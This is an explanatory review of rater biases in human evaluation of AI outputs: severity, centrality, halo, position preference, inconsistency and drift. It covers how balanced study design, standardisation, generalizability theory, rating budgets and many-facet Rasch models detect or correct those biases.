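# Modelling annotator and evaluator biases in human evaluation of AI outputs

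## How people rate AI outputs and where rating errors come from

In human evaluation of AI outputs, people score, label or compare what AI systems produce, such as answers to questions, summaries, translations and chatbot replies. Developers use the results to decide which of two systems is better and to train new ones. Computer scientists call the people who do this work annotators, evaluators, labellers or judges. Specialists in exam marking, who have studied the same problem for much longer, call them raters.

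Some raters are harsher than others, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some change their minds when they see the same item again. Each rater usually sees only part of the material, so one system can look worse than another merely because of who scored it. Researchers take three broad approaches to these differences. Some try to remove them by planning the study well, some estimate each rater's bias and correct for it, and some want to keep them because people want different things from AI.

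Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, note that human judgements enter every stage of training AI systems to behave as people want, from curating data to auditing the finished system. They list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in this process. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, contrast AI work with large exam boards, which train big pools of career markers and, according to some research, see few large rater effects. AI companies often hire from crowdsourcing sites or bring in experts for short projects, and in a small, lightly trained pool, a few unusual raters can change the result.

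### Three rating formats

The most familiar format is a score on a scale. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) asked American workers to score AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. A 1 meant someone would have to start from scratch, and a 9 meant better than an average human worker's output. Each participant scored five answers to a task, each from a different model, and the study gathered 60,845 ratings. Scores like these let researchers compare many systems and follow progress over time. The researchers counted 7 or more as good enough for a manager to accept, and the median score was exactly 7. A rater one point harsher than the rest would therefore fail a typical answer that the others would pass.

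Category labels suit questions about what kind of thing an output is. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), raters read chatbot replies to a scripted user whose worries about online privacy grow into a delusion over thirty daily messages. They placed each reply in one of four stages, from taking the user's claims at face value to consistently treating them as a mental health problem. Translation researchers use a more detailed scheme in which raters highlight each error, name its type (such as a mistranslation or grammar mistake) and mark it as major or minor. A formula then turns these marks into a score.

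In the third format, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. Developers rely on such choices for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. They fit a "reward model" to the choices to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters can also use a scale to indicate how much better one output is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one of which was written with access to personal facts about them. They could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or call the two about the same.

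### The main rater errors

*Severity* is a rater's consistent tendency to give the same outputs lower scores than other raters do, and leniency is the opposite. For example, two people might rank the same ten chatbot answers in the same order, but one gives mostly 5s while the other, more severe rater gives mostly 4s.

*Centrality* is a rater's tendency to use the middle of the scale and avoid its ends. On a seven-point scale, such a rater gives a brilliant answer 5 and a useless one 3, so a large difference in quality between two systems becomes a small difference in their scores.

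*Halo* occurs when one impression influences several scores. For example, a rater might give a smoothly written answer about drug doses 6 for clarity and then, without checking the dose, 6 for accuracy. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight raters judged how similar pairs of AI answers were, and three of the pairs had quite different content but the same headers, bullet points, openings and closings. The raters scored these three pairs high for similarity of form (3.6 to 4.1 out of 5) and low for similarity of meaning (1.8 to 2.5), so the shared layout did not visibly affect the meaning scores. Compared with ordinary pairs with dissimilar content, these pairs had lower meaning scores but equal or slightly higher overall scores. This is at most weak evidence of halo, because the instructions allowed presentation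 to count towards the overall impression.

A rater with a *position preference* favours answers shown in a particular place, such as on the left, whatever their content. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a classic demonstration in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson offered people four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Mertens and colleagues faced the same risk because they showed the five answers in a fixed order for their first 12,640 ratings and randomised the order only afterwards. Adjusting for position barely changed their main result.

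*Inconsistency* means that a rater gives different judgements of the same item. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one person had rated the same exchange, in which a user typed "Hello" and a chatbot offered to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They think many such answers express no opinion, because a greeting gives a rater nothing to judge. In other cases the rater forms a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, name two known mechanisms. Irrelevant alternatives shift people's choices, and people's estimates move towards a number they saw earlier. Similarly, a rater who has just read three terrible summaries can overrate a mediocre one.

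*Drift* is a change in a rater's standard over time. After two weeks of weak summaries, a rater may give a 5 to one that would have earned a 4 on the first day. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) lists drift, severity, centrality and halo as long-documented effects when people mark essays. A researcher can distinguish drift from inconsistency by placing the same items early and late in a rater's queue, because drift moves scores in one direction while inconsistency scatters them in both.

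Raters' explanations are weak evidence of how they reached their ratings, so researchers have to look for bias in the ratings themselves. Wu had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then, on the page that asked for their reasons, secretly replaced the answer they had chosen with the one they had rejected. The raters failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One of them praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. The original choices may still have been sensible.

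### When the same person rates the same item twice

Repeated ratings are the most direct way to measure inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). When they had first rated one answer much better, they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%). When they had rated it only slightly better, they did so in 17 of 29 (59%). The researchers dropped these weaker preferences when they tested their reward model.

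We can estimate an error rate from the 68% by assuming that a rater has a settled preference about each pair but picks the other answer with probability q on any given occasion. Two choices match if both follow the preference or both go against it, which happens with probability (1 − q)² + q². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives q = 0.2, so about one choice in five went against the rater's own preference. The assumption is crude because q is surely larger for close pairs, and participants could also answer "about the same" the second time. Seventy-five repeats from ten people are also too few for a precise estimate. Still, one in five is a lot of noise in the kind of data developers use for training.

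Qiu and colleagues found more consistent raters. Each of their eight participants saw three pairs a second time, with the two answers in reverse order and at least twelve other items in between, giving 24 repeats for each kind of score. Raters gave exactly the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and their scores never changed by more than one point on the five-point scale. Two different raters came within one point in only 78% to 84% of comparisons. Raters agreed with themselves more than with each other, as we would expect if part of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between them. However, their consistency may also reflect that similarity is easier to judge than quality, or that raters remember their earlier scores better after twelve items than after three days.

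Existing datasets contain accidental repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies, for near-identical items that one person had rated more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points.

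The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts, so filtering out noisy raters can change the conclusions as well as reduce noise. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower harm scores may be mechanical, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room for self-contradiction.

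Annotators who label errors seem to miss errors more often than they mark false ones. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators review their own earlier error marks without telling them whose marks they were. The translators kept 81% to 83% of the marks and deleted 10% or 11%, but they also added new ones equal to 30% to 41% of the original number. They could see the old marks as they worked, so the share they kept probably overstates their consistency. When they reviewed a colleague's marks, they kept only 62% to 67%.

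A repeat test, in which a rater scores the same outputs twice, can miss differences between raters that stay the same each time. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each can apply that reading consistently. A rater can also be consistently harsh.

### A basic equation

The simplest model of a score separates the lasting part of a rater's behaviour from the accidental part:

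observed score = latent quality of the output − severity of the rater + noise

In symbols:

xᵢⱼ = θᵢ − sⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the score that rater j gives to output i, and θᵢ is the latent (unobserved) quality that the researcher wants to measure. The severity sⱼ is positive for a harsh rater and negative for a lenient one. The noise εᵢⱼ varies from one rating to the next and averages out to zero. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, extends the same idea to scales with ordered steps.

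Among the other errors, inconsistency means that a rater's noise is widely spread, and drift means that sⱼ changes from week to week. Centrality requires an extra parameter that shrinks the gap between the scores of good and bad outputs, and halo correlates the noise in the several scores that a rater gives to one output. When a rater chooses between two outputs, severity cancels, since (θ₁ − s) − (θ₂ − s) = θ₁ − θ₂, but position preference and inconsistency remain.

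Severity in this equation is always relative to other raters. If every output were one point better and every rater one point harsher, the scores would be the same, so an error shared by all raters biases the estimate of quality and can't be detected from the scores.

Differences in rater severity can reverse a ranking even when every rater is careful. Suppose system A has a true quality of 5.0 and system B 4.5, and two raters share the work. One scores outputs at their true quality, and the other scores them one point lower. If scheduling happens to give the harsher rater 80% of A's outputs but only 20% of B's, A averages 4.2 and B averages 4.3.

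| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Share scored by the harsh rater | 80% | 20% |
| Average deduction | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Observed average | 4.2 | 4.3 |

B now appears better, with a mean of 4.3 against A's 4.2. The observed gap is the true gap minus the harsh rater's severity times the difference in that rater's share of each system's outputs: 0.5 − 1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.1. Collecting more ratings in the same proportions would average out the noise, but the means would converge to 4.2 and 4.3, and the wrong ranking would look more certain. If the harsh rater had scored half of each system's outputs, the means would have been 4.5 for A and 4.0 for B, which preserves the true gap of 0.5.

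### What agreement statistics leave out

Researchers usually check human ratings with an agreement statistic. The simplest is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but raters can agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate one would expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Say that two raters each label 90 of 100 chatbot replies as safe, and they agree on 84 replies. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. An agreement rate of 84% turns out to be barely better than luck. A weighted version of kappa treats a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one.

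Krippendorff's alpha instead compares the observed disagreement, Dₒ, with the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, and equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. It can handle any number of raters, ordered scales and missing ratings, so it is convenient when each rater has seen only some of the outputs. For both statistics, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

These figures depend on the outputs as well as on the raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish examined 371 summaries from a dataset built to compare AI systems that summarise news articles. At least two people had scored each summary from 1 to 7. Raters gave identical scores for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa was only .50, and for coherence it was .31. The researchers attribute the low kappa values to raters giving so many 7s that chance agreement was already high.

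A single agreement figure also cannot show which rater is biased, or in which direction. Kappa, for example, stays the same if the two raters are swapped. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, alpha for the four stages was .761, which looks respectable, but one of the four raters consistently placed replies at higher stages, with a mean of 2.47 against 2.09 to 2.21 for the others. Weighted kappa was about .69 between this rater and the others, and .91 to .95 among the other three. The pairwise kappas identify the unusual rater and the means show the direction of the difference, but neither shows who was right, because the other three could have made the same mistake.

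Correlation, another common check, does not detect differences in severity. If one rater scores every output exactly one point below another, the correlation between them is still 1. Sunkavalli compared twelve AI models that marked student essays. Their correlations with human scores all lay between .47 and .56, but their severities differed by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Correlation would miss such differences between human raters too.

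### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about whether corrected results are closer to the truth. Correcting for rater severity can put A back above B, but quality can't be observed directly, so researchers seldom have a known correct ranking to check the new one against.

They also disagree about how much anyone can learn from only a few judgements per rater. A rater who gives low marks to all five answers they score may be harsh, or may have been given five bad answers.

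Researchers still disagree about whether prior knowledge of raters, such as their past ratings, demographics or stated values, reduces the number of judgements a study needs. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in their data. This finding does not show whether such traits predict severity or preferences any better.

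## The case for removing rater bias through study design

The simplest way to deal with rater bias is to design the study so that the bias affects every system equally. If each rater scores all the systems on the same inputs, a harsh rater lowers every system's average by the same amount, and the differences between systems don't change. Researchers then don't need to know who is harsh, so they don't need a statistical model of raters, which might rely on wrong assumptions, or enough ratings from each person to fit one. People who hold this view accept that raters are biased, but think that assigning raters to outputs carefully makes most correction unnecessary.

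### How severity cancels

Severity cancels when a rater scores two outputs, just as it does when the rater chooses between them. Suppose that systems A and B both respond to input i with outputs of latent quality aᵢ and bᵢ, and that rater j scores both:

difference in scores = (aᵢ − sⱼ + ε) − (bᵢ − sⱼ + ε′) = (aᵢ − bᵢ) + (ε − ε′)

The rater's severity cancels out, however large it is, and averaging over many inputs reduces the noise. Raters don't need equal workloads. In the earlier example, systems A and B had true qualities of 5.0 and 4.5, and one rater scored everything a point too low. If that rater scores both systems on 90% of the inputs, A averages 4.1 and B averages 3.6, so the gap is still 0.5.

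Severity also cancels if it depends on the input. A rater may be stricter about legal texts than about recipes, but will apply that strictness to both systems' versions of the same legal text. Giving each rater equal numbers of outputs from each system without matching the inputs protects less well, because the rater might see system A's legal texts and system B's recipes.

Some errors remain in the difference between the systems' scores, including centrality and any error that all raters share. A rater who likes A's style will favour A on every input, and drift cancels only if raters see the systems in mixed order. The absolute scores still depend on who gave them. In the example, A averaged 4.1 although its true quality was 5.0. Balanced assignment therefore helps show whether A beats B, but not whether A reaches a fixed pass mark.

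### Balanced assignment in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have taken this approach furthest. In the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition, raters scored only some of each system's documents, and the selection differed between systems. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, re-evaluated ten sets of translations from that round, including some written by humans. They hired six professional translators for each language pair, and each translator marked the errors in all ten versions of the documents they received.

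These raters differed a lot in severity. For Chinese to English, their average error scores ranged from 3.50 to 6.27, so the harshest gave almost 80% more error points than the most lenient. Part of that spread may come from the documents, since no two raters had exactly the same set. But each rater's severity affected all ten versions alike. In the same year, Knowles (2021) argued in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* that WMT's rating procedure had moved so far from its original statistical assumptions that its rankings were in doubt.

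In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) measured how much the assignment matters. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translations from English into German and Chinese, with three professional raters per document. They then simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings under different assignment rules. They judged each rule by the chance that a repeat study would preserve the direction of every statistically significant difference found in the first.

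Giving all versions of a document to the same rater roughly doubled this chance for German, compared with assigning outputs freely. Balancing only the number of outputs from each system also helped a lot, but usually less, which is consistent with the algebra.

Rankings for German were more stable when raters shared the work equally, but rankings for Chinese were more stable when a few raters did most of it. Riley and colleagues attribute the difference to an unusual pattern in their Chinese data, in which raters disagreed about individual documents but agreed closely about the systems overall. They still recommend dividing the work equally, and training raters to reduce the disagreement. They also warn that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one.

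### Standardising each rater's scores

Many researchers also adjust the scores after collecting them. The usual method is to subtract each rater's mean score and divide by that rater's standard deviation:

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

Standardising each rater's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 removes differences in severity and in how widely raters spread their scores, without an elaborate model. However, it assumes that all raters received outputs of about the same quality.

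Suppose two equally strict raters happen to receive outputs from different systems. The first scores three outputs from system A as 5, 6 and 7, and the second scores three from system B as 2, 3 and 4. Both sets have a standard deviation of 1, so standardising each rater's scores turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. The systems are now tied, although A was three points better.

The loss is smaller when both raters score outputs from both systems. If one rater scores a proportion p of A's outputs and 1 − p of B's, the other does the reverse, and the systems have the same number of outputs, then subtracting each rater's mean multiplies the true gap by 4p(1 − p). In the first section's example, where p was 0.8, the raw averages put B ahead by 0.1 although A was better by 0.5. Subtracting the raters' means correctly puts A ahead, but by 0.32, which is only 64% of the true gap.

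With more systems, subtracting each rater's mean score can also put the systems in the wrong order. If one rater scores systems of quality 7 and 6 and another scores systems of quality 4 and 3, the 6 becomes −0.5 and the 4 becomes +0.5, so the worse system ranks above the better one. To tell a harsh rater from one who was given weak outputs, researchers need some overlap between raters (linkage) and a model that uses it.

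Under balanced assignment every rater sees the same mix of systems, so p = 0.5 and standardising does no such damage. But differences in severity already cancel out, so the main benefit left is to stop raters who spread their scores widely from dominating the average. The simulations by Riley and colleagues are consistent with this. Standardising made well-designed studies only somewhat more stable, and it helped most when the assignment was unbalanced. For Chinese, it could make freely assigned studies as stable as balanced ones. But the free assignment in these simulations was random, so no rater was systematically given the better systems. Standardising would be much riskier in a study where a rater was given better systems than the others.

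### Training and direct comparison

Researchers can also try to make raters judge more alike through training and detailed guidelines. The translation studies took this further by having raters mark individual errors instead of choosing an overall score. In the scoring formula that Freitag and colleagues used, a minor error usually carries a penalty of 1 point, a major error 5 and a completely garbled passage 25.

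The trained professionals still differed from the average by up to 20% for German and about 30% for Chinese. Riley and colleagues suspect that raters often disagree about whether an error is minor or major, a difference that changes the penalty fivefold under the scoring formula.

Training and recruitment can reduce errors that a whole group of raters share, which assignment can't do. Freitag and colleagues included a German translation that linguists had paraphrased as heavily as possible. On the same scale from 0 to 6, professionals ranked it above every machine system, while crowd workers ranked it below two of them, probably because they preferred literal translations that were easy to check. If most crowd workers share that preference, distributing the work more evenly among them won't remove it.

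Guidelines can also suppress legitimate differences. Knowles and Lo (2024) point out in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* that an ideal translation in one dialect may be wrong in another.

In direct comparison, the rater sees two outputs at once. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, using the balanced assignment from the 2024 study. The same three professionals rated all the translations of a document in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and saying which of the two was better.

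| | One at a time | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese to English | .22 | .25 | .24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, English to German | .23 | .36 | .24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

The clearest gain was in each rater's own consistency. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, raters marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 68% if they saw them together. The figures for English to German were 45% and 79%. The higher tie rates suggest that some differences between separately scored translations came from inconsistent marking.

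However, agreement between raters stayed low, and the system rankings barely changed. The team also collected the one-at-a-time ratings a year before the others, so some of the improvement may come from experience. Choosing without marking errors cost about a third less, but raters were more likely to call two systems equal. Position preference and shared errors remain in all such comparisons.

Even with balanced assignment, Song and colleagues standardised the error scores and excluded one Chinese-to-English rater who marked far more errors than the others. Dropping every segment (usually a sentence) this rater had scored cut the data from 377 segments to 220. The simple algebra applies when a harsh rater subtracts a fixed amount from each score. A rater who marks three times as many errors instead triples the differences between systems, which gives that rater three times the influence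 on the average. Some correction may still be worthwhile then.

### Variance components

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, helps researchers decide how many raters a design needs. It splits the variance of the scores into variance components, each with a different cause. If every rater scores every output, the basic equation in the first section gives three components: latent quality (the signal), rater severity and a remainder. The remainder combines random noise with raters' reactions to particular outputs, and researchers can separate the two only if raters score the same output more than once.

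*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for language researchers, includes a worked example with simulated scores. Three human raters use a 0-to-5 scale to score 120 requests written by learners of English. The variance is 0.871 for responses, 0.145 for raters and 0.391 for the remainder. These figures illustrate the method and don't describe real raters.

Reliability is the signal's share of the variance that matters for the comparison. Averaging over n raters divides the remainder by n:

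reliability = 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391/n)

The reliability is 0.871/1.262 = 0.69 for one rater and 0.871/1.001 = 0.87 for the mean of three. Neither calculation includes the rater variance of 0.145, so differences in severity don't lower the result. Leaving it out is correct if the same raters score every response and the only aim is to compare responses, since severity then cancels.

If different responses go to different raters, or if the absolute scores matter, severity counts as error too:

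reliability including severity = 0.871 / (0.871 + (0.145 + 0.391)/n)

One rater now gives 0.871/1.407 = 0.62, and three give 0.871/1.050 = 0.83.

| Raters per response | Same raters for every response | Severity counted as error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

In this example, three raters who all score every response achieve about what would otherwise take four. But the remaining variance is more than twice the rater variance, so a design that completely removes differences in severity still leaves most of the error. An estimate of rater variance from three people is also very rough.

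Comparing AI systems requires more components. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Reliability* sets out a version with separate effects for models, items (such as test questions) and raters, plus one for every combination of them. The combination of model and rater captures a rater's lasting preference for a particular model, which balanced assignment can't cancel and only adding more raters will average out.

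The chapter also stresses that reliability is not accuracy, because a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is perfectly reliable. For example, alongside the human scores, Kishore's tutorial simulates AI judges that favour long responses, and their combined scores reach a reliability of 0.93. The analysis counted the judges' shared preference for length as part of the signal.

### More items or more ratings per item

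Raters are expensive, so researchers who can afford 1,000 ratings have to choose between 1,000 items with one rating each and, say, 100 items with ten each. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) compare this choice to reviewing a restaurant, where a thousand people could each try one meal or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals.

For ranking systems by their average score, the answer is usually one rating per item. Let B be the total number of ratings of each system and K the number per item, so that there are B/K items. If the true gap between two systems varies from item to item with variance u², and the noise in each rating of the gap has variance e², then:

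variance of the estimated gap = (K × u² + e²) / B

When the total number of ratings is fixed, collecting more ratings per item (raising K) makes the results less stable. A second rating of the same item reduces only the rating noise, while rating a new item also reduces the error that comes from which items the study happened to include. Riley and colleagues found that, in their translation data, rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

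Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have reached different answers for other measures. Their studies test which of two AI models better matches reference labels supplied by people, such as whether a comment is toxic. They simulate human ratings from patterns in real datasets. They draw model A's responses from the same distribution as the human ones and model B's from a distorted version, so A is better by construction. They then calculate a p-value, roughly the chance of seeing an advantage this large if the models were equally good, and look for the cheapest design that brings it below 0.05.

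In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) compared models using numerical scores. Shifting the budget towards as many as 100 ratings per item helped when they measured the average distance between each model's scores and the human ones, but adding items helped more when they counted the items on which each model came closer. They concluded that the usual handful of ratings per item is too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, the average-distance measure needed at least 25 ratings per item.

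Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, did the same for category labels. When the measure was accuracy (how often a model matched the majority label), one or two ratings per item were usually best. Extra ratings help the worse model on this measure, because its majority label also converges to the right answer. When the measure compared the full spread of labels, the best designs had far more ratings per item. A comment that 51% of people call toxic has the same majority label as one that 95% call toxic, and it takes many ratings to distinguish them. On one dataset of social media comments, accuracy required 2,500 ratings at one per item, while a measure of the spread required only 1,000 at 120 per item.

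These budgets apply to a fairly large difference between the models, and smaller differences require larger budgets. The researchers haven't tested the recommended designs by collecting new ratings.

### Keeping track of who gave each rating

The two budget studies also treat every rating as if it came from a different person. In practice, one person often rates dozens or hundreds of items, and that person's habits affect all of those ratings.

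Suppose five raters each compare two systems on 1,000 inputs, and the 5,000 differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Treating the differences as independent gives a standard error of 1.5/√5,000, or about 0.02. But suppose raters also differ in how much they like one system's style, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Because the study samples only five people's tastes, this adds an error of 0.5/√5, or about 0.22. The true uncertainty is then about ten times the first estimate, and having the same five people rate more inputs would hardly reduce it.

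In May 2026, Pandita, Welty and colleagues from the same research group examined this problem in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings, drawing items and raters at random with replacement to imitate repeated studies. This required datasets that record who gave each rating, and few exist.

The most useful dataset was DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), in which all 123 raters judged the safety of all 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers also used the Stanford toxicity dataset, in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments in batches of 20, and D3code, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated 4,554 items for offensiveness.

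They compared three ways of resampling:

- *Same raters throughout.* The simulation draws a set of items and a set of raters, and uses those raters' judgements of every item. A harsh rater is then harsh across the whole simulated study. This requires a complete table like that of DICES.
- *New raters for each item.* The simulation draws items and then, separately for each item, draws from the people who rated it. This breaks the link between one person's ratings of different items, as the earlier budget studies did.
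- *Batches.* The simulation draws batches of items, then items within each batch, and then one group of raters for the whole batch. This matches how the toxicity dataset came about.

As in the earlier studies, one model matched the human ratings and the other was a deliberately worsened copy. The researchers repeated each simulation 1,000 times, with eight measures and total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings. The table shows the results with 30% of the worse model's responses scrambled.

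| | New raters for each item | Raters tracked across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES: p-value for accuracy with 5,000 ratings | 0.019 | 0.045 |
| DICES: p-value for average gap in label shares with 1,000 ratings | 0.020 | 0.032 |
| Toxicity: ratings needed for accuracy | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity: ratings needed for average gap in label shares | 500 | 1,000 |

Tracking raters means using the same raters throughout for DICES and using batches for the toxicity data. Three other measures on the toxicity data also went from 500 ratings to 2,500.

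The change in the DICES p-value for accuracy looks modest, since both values are below 0.05, but it matters more when the models are closer. With 20% of responses scrambled, accuracy reached significance at 25,000 ratings when the simulation drew new raters for each item, but not even at 50,000 when it tracked raters.

The number of raters helps explain the toxicity result. The most efficient design for accuracy used one rating per comment. With a new rater for each comment, 500 ratings involve 500 separate draws of a rater. When each rater instead rates a batch of 20 comments, the same 500 ratings involve only 25 draws. Each rater's severity then affects 20 comments, so results vary more between simulated studies. An analysis that ignores who gave each rating misses this extra variation. Drawing the comments in batches may also account for some of the increase.

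Pandita and colleagues conclude that evaluation datasets should have more raters per item. On DICES, the best number of raters per item for the average gap in label shares rose from 40 to 100 once they tracked raters. But the same people rate every item in that simulation, so adding people always adds ratings to each item. A real study could rotate a large pool of raters through the items, with one or two ratings on each, and still have each rater score all the systems on the same input, as Riley and colleagues recommend. The simulations on DICES did not test this combination.

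## The case for estimating rater bias: models for scores

Balanced assignment isn't always possible. Researchers may be using ratings that someone else collected, or may lose a rater halfway through a study. They may also want to know whether a system reaches a fixed pass mark. In such cases psychometricians, who study measurement in psychology and education, estimate each rater's bias and correct the scores for it. They treat a rating as a measurement with known kinds of error, and think researchers can usually estimate the size of those errors from the ratings themselves.

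*Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) catalogues the many rater errors that researchers had studied over the previous 75 years and shows how to measure five of them, including severity, centrality and halo. Training doesn't remove all of these errors. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes analysed 18 raters who marked essays for a German exam on a scale from 2 to 5. They had been trained extensively, yet the harshest would have given the same essays 1.23 points less, on average, than the most lenient. The usual advice in this field is to train raters to be consistent and use a statistical model to correct the remaining differences in severity, because a model can correct a bias only if it is steady.

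### The many-facet Rasch model

The basic equation in the first section subtracts severity from the score itself. This fails near the ends of a scale, because an output that gets 5 out of 5 from one rater can't get 6 from a more lenient one. The equation also treats every step on the scale as equally large, although moving from 4 to 5 may take a bigger improvement than moving from 3 to 4.

The many-facet Rasch model, which the psychometrician J. M. Linacre set out in 1989, instead predicts the probability of each score. It uses logits, which are the natural logarithms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50% equals 0 logits, 73% is about 1 logit and 88% is about 2. Probabilities below 50% have negative logits.

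Take two neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4. A better output should make the 4 more likely:

ln(P₄ / P₃) = θ − τ₄

P₄ and P₃ are the probabilities of the two scores, and θ is the output's latent quality. The threshold τ₄ is the quality at which a 3 and a 4 are equally likely. Each pair of neighbouring scores has its own threshold, so the steps can differ in size. If raters score several criteria, such as accuracy and fluency, some will be harder to do well on, so the model subtracts a difficulty d. It then subtracts the rater's severity s. For output i, criterion m, rater j and score k:

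ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θᵢ − dₘ − sⱼ − τₖ

Suppose a scale from 1 to 5 has thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3 logits. Two raters score an output of quality 1 on a criterion of difficulty 0. The lenient rater has a severity of −1 and the harsh rater +1. For the step from 3 to 4, the lenient rater's logit is 1 − 0 − (−1) − 1 = 1, so a 4 is e¹, or 2.7, times as likely as a 3. The harsh rater's logit is 1 − 0 − 1 − 1 = −1, so a 4 is only 0.37 times as likely as a 3. Repeating this for the other steps, and making the probabilities add up to 100%, gives:

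| Score | Lenient rater | Harsh rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 21% |
| 3 | 21% | 56% |
| 4 | 57% | 21% |
| 5 | 21% | 1% |
| Average | 3.98 | 3.00 |

The output will probably get a 4 from one rater and a 3 from the other. For an excellent output of quality 4, the same two raters would average 4.88 and 4.40. The gap shrinks from about one point to half a point because the lenient rater's average is already close to the top of the scale.

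### Estimating the model and correcting scores

Researchers know none of these quantities in advance, so they use software to find the values that make the observed ratings most probable. Severity is only relative, so they also have to choose a zero point, usually the average severity. Programs use different methods to find the values. Critics fault the method in Facets, a popular program, because its estimates don't necessarily converge to the true values as the data grow, though other specialists consider the differences between the programs' estimates negligible in practice.

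The corrected score, or "fair average", is the score the model predicts a rater of average severity would give. In the German exam, one writer happened to get the two harshest raters and averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4. The fair average was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Another writer got two lenient raters, and the correction lowered the score from 4.50 to 4.12, which moved the writer from level 5 to level 4. Each result was based on only six scores. The first writer's estimate was 2.0 standard errors above the boundary between the levels, and the second's was 1.7 below it, so both changes are plausible but not certain.

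In the basic model, correcting for rater bias doesn't change the ranking if every rater scores every output on every criterion, because an output's total score then contains all the information about its quality. The correction can reorder outputs only if they had different raters.

### Thresholds and centrality

The equation above gives all raters the same thresholds. Replacing τₖ with τⱼₖ gives each rater a separate set, which researchers can use to measure centrality, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. A large spread in a rater's thresholds indicates centrality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say this too, but they contradict it earlier by describing such raters as having closely spaced thresholds.

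On the five-point scale above, a rater of severity 0 is most likely to give a 3 when an output's quality lies between the second and third thresholds, −1 and 1. A rater who prefers the middle of the scale gives 3s to a wider range of outputs, so their lower thresholds are lower and their upper thresholds are higher, for example −6, −2, 2 and 6. For this rater, a 3 is the most likely score for any output of quality between −2 and 2. An output of quality 3 gets a 5 only 4% of the time, compared with 47% from the first rater. The standard deviation of the thresholds is 4.5, double the first rater's 2.2.

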